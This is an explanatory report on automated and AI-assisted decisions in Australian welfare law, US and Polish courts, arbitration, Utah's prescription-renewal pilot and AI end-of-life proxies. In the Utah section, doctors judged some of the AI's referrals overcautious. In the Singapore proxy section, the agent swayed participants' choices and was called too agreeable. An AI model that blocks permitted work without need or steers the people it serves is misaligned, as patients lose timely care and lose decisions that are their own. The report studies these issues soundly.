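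Whether a task can safely be handed to software depends on its inputs as well as its formula. If the same inputs fit two different answers, as $26,000 fits both a debt of $5,200 and no debt, somebody has to find out more before the right answer can be calculated. If employers had reported pay for each fortnight, most of these decisions would have been arithmetic, and software could have made them without this error.

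Robodebt does not show that a more capable system would have made the same mistake. A current AI agent could write to the employer, read the payslips and question a debt that did not match the file, which would cover much of the work that the scheme removed. The case can't help settle whether an agency should also let the agent decide when the evidence justifies a demand for money, because Robodebt's program never weighed any evidence. It also doesn't show that human oversight would have been enough, since officials who had received legal warnings kept the scheme running.

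### Changes to Australian law

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations about both the unlawful method and automation. On the method, for example, it recommended that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. On automation, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions. It also said agencies should explain their automated systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them.

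In November 2023 the government accepted all the numbered recommendations at least in principle, but it promised only to consider the framework and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. By mid-2026 it had given the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. Openness has also been slow to improve. In October 2025 the information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

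From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must state what kinds of personal information computer programs use and what kinds of significant decisions the programs make or substantially help to make. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) explains that the requirement covers simple rule-based software. It would cover a scheme like Robodebt, but an agency could truthfully say that it used tax data to find overpayments without revealing that it averaged the data. Publishing the rules, as the Commission recommended, would have exposed the averaging.

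Two bills take opposite approaches to judgement. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced one in September 2026 that would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). That ban would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the debt decisions were not discretionary, but the bill's ban on unlawful automation and its compulsory risk assessments might have caught it. The other bill, a reform of disability insurance, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which, according to iTnews, include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Being satisfied that the evidence is sufficient is a state of mind, so the bill would let software take the kind of step in disability cases that Robodebt skipped. Ed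 Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that such decisions would be harder to review.

Agencies continue to automate decisions about vulnerable people. Brookes (2026) reported in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department had confirmed in October 2026 that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties. The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of software errors and failures to apply the law properly. It cited IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

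In aged care, human assessors still gather the facts about each person's needs. Since November 2025, a compulsory tool has used those facts to set the level of funding, and assessors have been unable to override it. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and were given less support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it. Unlike Robodebt, this system has a person who could notice an implausible result, but that person cannot change it.

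## Language models tested on judges' work

Language models can attempt to weigh evidence and interpret statutes, which Robodebt's software could not do, so researchers have begun comparing them with judges. John McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and two experiments at the University of Chicago Law School come close to testing his question. Eric Posner, a law professor there, and Shivam Saran gave language models two cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. The newest models followed the written law more closely than the judges did, which could be a strength or a weakness.

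### A war-crimes appeal

The first case was a slightly altered version of a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to read the case papers and decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision.

The case papers portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, although his character had no legal bearing on the appeal. A precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point of law, either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Combining these variations produced four versions of the case, and each judge saw only one.

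The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same four versions to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. This was the opposite of the pattern among the judges in the original research, but the same as the pattern among its law students.

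Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It still followed the precedent, and when it mentioned sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which the chatbot Claude drafted and they edited, suggests that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. One model's behaviour is weak evidence for that, and their second experiment counts against it.

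### Kansas law or Nebraska law

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The accident happened in one state, Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other. The judges had to choose which state's law applied.

Some of them had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule for such cases: a court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others "sat" in South Dakota, which has a standard. A court there applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann assumed that this meant the state where both parties lived, so they counted the following answers as correct:

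| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

They also made either the injured person or the person being sued more sympathetic, which doubled the four versions to eight.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment in *Silicon Formalism* with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model gave the correct answer every time and the judges did so in 52% of cases, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and its older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 50% each.

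Language models do not all apply the law strictly. GPT-4.1, released only four months before GPT-5, departed from the law about as often as the judges did. The original study had been public for years, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data, but it could also have been in GPT-4.1's without making that model any stricter.

### What 52% measures

The judges could have scored about 50% without guessing, although a coin toss between the two possible answers would also be right half the time. If every judge had applied the law of the place of the accident, all those in Wyoming would have been right and all those in South Dakota wrong. According to Spamann and Klerman's 2023 summary of the experiment, judges who were supposed to use the standard did tend to decide by the place of the accident. But some judges departed even from Wyoming's clear rule, and the difference between the two courts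 was not statistically significant.

*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, explains another weakness in the design. The rule always pointed to the place of the accident, and the standard always to the shared home. If more judges complied in Wyoming, they may have felt more tightly bound by a rule, or they may just have thought the place of the accident was the more sensible answer.

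"Correct" also means something different in each court. In Wyoming, anyone with a map can check the answer. In South Dakota, someone has to decide which connection to the case matters most, and Klerman and Spamann had decided that before the experiment began. A judge there who applied Kansas law to a Kansas accident might have misread the standard or given the place of the accident more weight than the parties' home. Posner and Saran count such answers as errors for consistency with the original study, but concede that they "may not always reflect true lawlessness". GPT-5's perfect score thus shows capability under Wyoming's rule, but under South Dakota's standard it shows that the model weighed the connections as Klerman and Spamann had.

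### Error or judgement?

These results could mean that judges make mistakes and the newest models do not. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that judges in the car case occasionally got facts or law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Compassion for one party cannot explain the judges' departures from the law, because sympathy made no measurable difference in that case.

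The war-crimes case is more troubling for the judges. Moor proposed assessing decisions made under fuzzy standards by the reasons people give for them. One way to check those reasons is to change a fact and see whether the decision changes. Spamann and Kloehn did this with judges. The defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, but they never mentioned it in their reasons, so a defendant who lost because of it would not have known what to contest. Posner objects that a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The objection is fair, but research in his own field shows that judges have the same problem.

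On the other reading, experienced judges depart from the law for reasons the models miss. *Judge AI* argues that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can avoid a bad outcome that the rules would produce. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Norton and Rapoport quote this passage and the argument behind it, which is that GPT-4o decided like the students and so must be the worse judge, unless students judge better than professionals.

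This does not follow, since professionals can be better judges overall and still do worse at this exercise, for instance because their clerks normally look up such points for them. Departing from the law also does not in itself show wisdom. In the car case, GPT-4.1 departed from it as often as the judges did, 50% of the time, and that would not be taken as evidence of mature discretion in the model.

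A better experiment would test whether judges depart from the law more often when following it does harm. Suppose a hundred judges decide a case in which a legal cap on damages leaves a paralysed passenger with a tenth of the cost of her care. Another hundred decide the same case, except that the injury is minor and the cap hardly matters. If 45 judges ignore the cap in the first group and 5 in the second, they are responding to the harm. If 25 ignore it in each group, error is the more likely explanation. Researchers could then show the rule to those who ignored it and ask them, in confidence, whether they stood by their decision. Judges who had misread the law would usually correct their decision, while those who had deliberately ignored it would defend their choice.

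The existing data contain a hint of this. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft notes that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap, and the later summary reports some bias in favour of the injured party under both the rule and the standard. Random mistakes would not favour one side. But the bias could come from a considered view of justice or from plain partiality, and the difference would matter to the people who have to pay.

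Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She first warns the lawyers that the result may hurt them and suggests that they settle. If she has to rule, she may do so orally instead of publishing an opinion, or add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. These choices take judgement, but neither experiment could record them, and in an experiment that offers two answers she would look like a strict formalist.

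More direct evidence for the second reading comes from six experiments in which people and three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) made about 50,000 decisions on short written cases. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. Lay people and legal professionals, including judges, balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. Whoever writes the instructions for such a model therefore decides in advance, for every case, whether law or fairness prevails.

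### Well-written judgments that failed an exam

Choosing between two outcomes is a small part of a judge's work. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, selects its members through an exam in which candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to decide a case and write the judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave this exam to three models from that year: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. The researchers had tuned their set-up on five past exams and let the models search a collection of Polish legal texts.

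The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, although their results in trials on past exams had looked good. They cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued weakly. When language models marked the answers, their marks often differed from those of the official examiners. An authority that used one model to check another's judgments could therefore miss important errors, and the parties before the chamber would then receive a document that reads like law but contains those errors.

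Asking a model to interpret a single word carries a similar risk. In 2024, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this, and the answer did not decide the case. Stein et al. (2026) reviewed experiments cited in support of using models this way and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. In their view, fluent text hides how far the models fall short of what legal interpretation requires.

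The Polish result also reflects the model tested, GPT-4.1, which did no better than chance in the car case. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from the same spring, earned grades from A+ to B on law school exams at the University of Maryland, where professors graded it on the same curve as their students. According to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*, the newer GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better in 2026. Because o3's grades were already near the top, there was little room to improve, and the comparison is weaker evidence about progress than it seems.

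### Rigid and ungrounded decisions in 2026

Newer models do much better on *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark meant to measure the balance between rules and circumstances. For the benchmark, lawyers prepared 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and wrote three judgments for each. The first records what the court decided, the second applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and the third argues from the story of the case on unsupported legal grounds.

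Imagine a father who steals medicine for a sick child. The court gives him a suspended sentence, the rigid judgment sends him to prison for the usual term, and the ungrounded one acquits him because stealing medicine is "not really theft". The benchmark assigns a model's decision to whichever of the three its outcome most resembles. Converted from percentages into cases, the results for the 128 cases used in the test were:

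| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The errors of the four commercial models at the top were more often towards rigidity, which fits the Chicago experiments, but they were so rare that this tendency is uncertain for some of the models. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often invented grounds. A town that chose a cheap local model to keep its files private could thus get the opposite fault from the one it would expect from GPT-5's record.

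The test is a limited measure of judgement for two reasons. It treats the court's decision as correct, so a model that proposed a better sentence would lose marks. GPT-5.6 also matched the court's exact sentence in 109 of the 128 cases. Human judges reading the same file would probably not agree that often, so the model may have recognised some of these publicly released cases, even though the researchers had changed the names and withheld the outcomes.

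Tu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3.8-27B in which separate agents establish each element of the offence before another applies the law. The system draws on notes about how courts have treated similar circumstances. With it, the number of decisions closest to the court's rose from 70 to 109. When the researchers removed the notes, the errors shifted back towards the rigid result. Some of what looks like a judge's feel for a case can evidently come from a record of earlier cases, though such a record preserves both the good sense and the prejudices of the courts that decided them.

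Consistency is the models' clearest advantage. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared prison sentences and found that every model tested came closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The study uses that average in place of the correct sentence, which is unknown. If five judges give the same offender two, three, four, five and six years, a model that gives four years is closer to the average than four of them. Offenders benefit if their sentence no longer depends on which judge is sitting that day. But a program that always returned the average would get a perfect score, even when all the judges were too harsh.

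### What judges hand over

In a random-sample survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% had used one for legal research. The blogger Althouse (2026) points out that these figures include only judges who admitted using AI.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, is one of the most open users of AI. In a Washington Post interview quoted by Althouse, he said his clerks would spend up to an hour on a chronology of events that AI produces instantly. He called the tool "just an extra set of eyes". Albright, another Texas judge, also recommends AI in *Judges On AI* for administrative work and for organising material, so that judges have more time for the contested issues. These tasks have a fixed goal, but a chronology can leave out a crucial document, as the summary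 of the bus driver's file did.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on an interview in which a trial judge described using AI as an adjunct in an election-law case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. Judge Edith Jones, quoting a senator, wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource that judgment. She was not certain that the interview concerned the case before her. She drew the same limit as the AI Act's recital on courts, but gave no test for telling when support has become substitution.

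A federal ruling in August 2026 shows how little a losing party can do if a judge leaves a decision to AI. Phillips sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had left her entire decision to AI. Judges are normally immune from such suits, but he argued that a ruling made this way was not a judge's act. The court disagreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, because issuing a decision in a pending case is plainly part of a judge's job. It did not decide whether she had used AI or whether she would have been allowed to. Phillips could still appeal against the judge's ruling, but an appeal corrects legal errors, and a ruling might be free of those even if no person had considered it.

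Judges who welcome the technology mostly still want a person to make the final decision. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a panel at which Newsom said that AIs "are already lawyering", but the panellists agreed that a model should not be the final arbiter of a dispute. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner was concerned more with accountability than with judgement. He said that even when a case is evenly balanced, he would want a person to toss the coin, so that people could dispute the result.

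### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts in using AI. Its authority comes from an agreement between the parties, who can choose who decides their dispute and how. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, has developed an AI arbitrator under its president, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan. As chief justice, she reviewed complaints that lower courts had overlooked evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports the argument that the system would make mistakes, as judges do, but would not be short of time.

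When the association introduced the system in November 2025, it limited it to construction disputes that the parties had agreed to settle on documents alone. Nobody has to assess a witness's honesty in such a case, and the loser usually owes money, which can be repaid. The system sets out the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. A builder and a client disputing an unpaid invoice may gladly agree to this for a faster and cheaper decision, but a defendant in a criminal court has made no such agreement.

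## Medicine: renewing prescriptions and speaking for a patient

Mistakes in medicine are often harder to repair than an arbitrator's wrong ruling on a builder's invoice, where the builder can get the money back. Since the start of 2026, Utah has been testing whether AI can renew prescriptions. This seems to need only capability, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose. Saying whether an unconscious patient would want doctors to restart her heart seems to need only judgement, and researchers in Singapore have tried out an AI agent in that role.

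### What Utah's system may renew

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular regulations so that a company can test a technology under supervision. In October 2025 it signed a twelve-month agreement with Doctronic, which offers medical advice from a chatbot and video appointments with doctors. State and federal laws do not normally let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

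The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. Despite its title, this is the signed text. The 192 drugs on its list include common treatments for high blood pressure, depression and diabetes, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners.

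The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The monitoring exclusion is fairly loose. The list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and metformin, for diabetes, even though the memorandum names thyroid tests and kidney values among the results that could inform a renewal.

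Suppose a retired teacher in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Her prescription has run out, and the nearest clinic has no appointments for five weeks. She proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The system compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed to her. It then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent blood tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

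The system must pass her request to a Utah-licensed doctor if Surescripts shows a newer dose, if her information conflicts, or if her condition suggests a complication from the drug. It must also do so if the complexity of her case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't define. She or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

Doctors check less as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

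Several criteria favour automating prescription renewals. The goal is already set, guidelines cover what to ask, and a doctor can check the result. A bad renewal lasts at most three months before the patient has to ask again. Leaving patients without their medicines also does harm. The memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines.

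### What a pharmacy record leaves out

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The doctor's approval dealt with the immediate danger, but the later phases are meant to do without it.

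The board's concern would be justified if the teacher had lost fifteen kilos since her last appointment. Her old dose may now push her blood pressure too low. She feels faint when she stands up but blames the summer heat, so she reports no side effects. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, and a clinician who has to work out whether the drug or something else caused it. A current language model could often do that, but not for the teacher, because she hasn't mentioned the faintness and nobody has measured her blood pressure.

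The state's AI office accepted much of this in its memorandum of 6 May. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, while a full medical record may also show falling blood pressure, new kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office conceded that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. But it pointed out that doctors' practices often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that a Utah pharmacist can already give a 30-day emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider.

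The comparison is fair for one renewal, since the teacher's alternative may be a doctor who never sees her, or no tablets. It gets weaker with each further renewal, because an emergency refill is meant to be temporary. The agreement limits how often a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, but it relies on the accepted standard for each drug rather than setting its own number.

The office decided against making access to medical records compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason. For some riskier drugs it proposed firmer rules:

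| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding and related risks before each refill and send any "yes" to a doctor; first supply of 30 days; doctor's visit at about day 90 |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
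| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; doctor's visit at day 90 |

These rules settle in advance some questions that would otherwise need judgement. If a patient's kidney test is a month overdue, somebody has to weigh the danger of renewing her prescription without a current result against the danger of leaving her untreated. The office proposed an answer for chlorthalidone, much as an Austrian authority can decide how to use its discretion before automating a decision. It proposed no such answer for lisinopril, so the outcome there depends on Doctronic's guidelines and on when its system refers a case to a doctor.

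### What the early checks measured

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its system and a doctor disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

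TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months as percentages. Out of every 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

| System's recommendation | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought the system overcautious | 9 |

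The doctors thus agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two approved 97% of the total. This second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the renewals the first doctor had approved. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent review.

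A more basic limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the teacher's file lists no side effects, two careful doctors will both approve the renewal. The 91% figure is evidence of capability, because it shows that the system applies guidelines much as doctors do, but it doesn't measure how often the system misses something a doctor would have found. To measure that, the state could have a nurse examine a random sample of approved patients and count how many should have had a different dose.

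The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company will check a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, because doctors had found some of its referrals overcautious. The state said it was in no hurry for that change.

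Utah announced three more pilots with outside evaluators in October 2026, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). One, run by August AI, also renews prescriptions and screens patients for suicide risk. Another, run by Nolla Health, lets AI prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). No clinician has already chosen the drug in that pilot, so one of the main reasons for starting with renewals doesn't apply.

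### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Under the agreement, a patient harmed by the system keeps every legal claim against Doctronic. The state also promised not to enforce certain licensing and professional-conduct rules against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be named as the prescriber. After the first phase, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never considered it. In the grants office, the signature on a refusal showed who had to give reasons for it, but a doctor who is only named on a prescription may be unable to explain why it was renewed.

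Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was more. In May, Utah's AI office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals, because the system was in practice exercising clinical judgement. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But the health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company bears a doctor's responsibility, mostly because the question has not yet come before them.

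### Training an AI agent to speak for you

Advance care planning means working out in advance what treatment you would want if you could no longer say so. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI agent as their proxy for such decisions. Most had lived through a serious illness, either their own or a family member's. Six could not name anybody they trusted to decide for them.

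The agent ran on GPT-4o. Participants first told it which activities mattered to them and what they wanted from medical care, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios and decided in each whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after choosing. They could correct the agent after each scenario, and their comments went into its instructions for the next.

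Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. But participants answered after reading the agent's reasons, and in nine of the 65 cases they had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched their first choices in 56 cases, or 75%.

Some of those matches were easy, because most people want CPR after a treatable infection and refuse it when they have only weeks to live. The table therefore compares the agent with a fixed rule that uses no personal information, which is to accept CPR in the two milder scenarios and refuse it in the three graver ones.

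| Scenario | Participants who wanted CPR (of 15) | Agent matched | Fixed rule matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years to live | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Nursing home, high costs | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, family in conflict | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| All | 32 of 75 | 56 | 53 |

Overall, the agent did only slightly better than the rule. It was clearly better in the two scenarios that divided participants most, where personal knowledge ought to help, but it lost most of that advantage in the chemotherapy scenario. The study had fifteen participants and used a model from 2024, so none of these differences is reliable.

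### What participants wanted from it

One man agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios but still said of life-support decisions that "the bot cannot make it", so he was evidently not objecting to its accuracy. Another participant trusted only doctors to decide, and a third wanted a person to witness the training because it felt cold with "just me and the bot".

Others would have given the agent more authority. One woman who had seen heart failure in others preferred it to relatives, who would want her to live no matter what, and to doctors, who she believed would be legally required to attempt CPR. Someone else hoped that an independent recommendation would spare a participant's children from having to decide.

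Many instead wanted to use the agent to rehearse situations, find out what they thought and start a conversation with elderly parents. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he had told the doctor the wrong thing. An agent could have helped him by repeating her wish, without deciding anything. Sim and colleagues favour this advocate role, in which the agent would speak for the patient while a person kept responsibility. In Singapore, doctors make the final decision on resuscitation anyway, because neither a care plan nor an appointed human proxy can bind them.

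### How well relatives guess

The usual ethical standard for a proxy is substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well relatives do this by asking patients about imagined situations and having the relatives predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the relatives were right 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

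*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a newer review, found a median agreement of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. It is unclear how much it helps to discuss the patient's wishes beforehand. The review of 16 studies found no significant benefit, but a small 1994 study found that proxies who had done so were considerably more accurate.

Even these percentages can overstate how well relatives predict patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and relatives about treatment after a stroke. Relatives correctly predicted 192 of the patients' answers about a clot-dissolving drug, but always guessing "yes" would have been right 195 times. Across four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, never exceeded 0.18.

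Relatives do try to follow the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people deciding for a partner believed they should respect the partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Even a patient's stated wishes may have little effect. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' expressed preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

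### The case for an AI proxy

An AI proxy therefore doesn't need to be very accurate to improve on what happens now. It wouldn't be influenced by an inheritance or the fear of losing a mother. It could also help when a family disagrees. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagreed strongly about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive. Other patients have nobody close to speak for them, and estranged relatives and court-appointed proxies often do no better than chance, according to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*.

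The patient can also test an AI proxy before deciding whether to appoint it. Over several years, she could put two hundred situations to it and correct its answers, which few people would do with a daughter. If she then appoints it, its authority comes from her, as an arbitrator's comes from the parties. Insisting on grounds of human dignity that a relative must decide instead would overrule the patient's own choice.

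This is a strong argument, but it depends on the agent representing her views without having shaped them. Some of the nine participants' decisions changed after they read the agent's reasons, which may reflect better thinking or simple persuasion. One participant complained that the agent was too agreeable to help him think through the scenarios. A patient could guard against both problems by answering new scenarios before the agent comments on them, and testing the agent only against those answers.

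*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns of another problem with predictors that learn from medical records, which often contain too little about what marginalised patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. A model could therefore wrongly predict that patients who distrust hospitals want every possible treatment. People who had made such decisions for relatives feared the opposite, that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. Of the 26 interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide.

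### Why the two tasks need different treatment

The question of whether to renew the teacher's prescription usually has a medically right answer, even if two doctors sometimes disagree about it. Substituted judgement has a right answer only if the patient had a settled view. She may never have imagined her present condition, or may have faced a hard choice in which neither option was better for her. One participant wanted CPR in most scenarios, although she thought it seldom worked, so that her children would know somebody had tried. A proxy that considered only her survival or comfort would have missed this reason.

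An AI proxy is also much harder to check. A nurse can measure the teacher's blood pressure next week, but nobody can ask the unconscious patient whether the proxy was right. Researchers can test a proxy only by comparing its predictions with what people said about imagined situations, and people may feel differently once they are ill.

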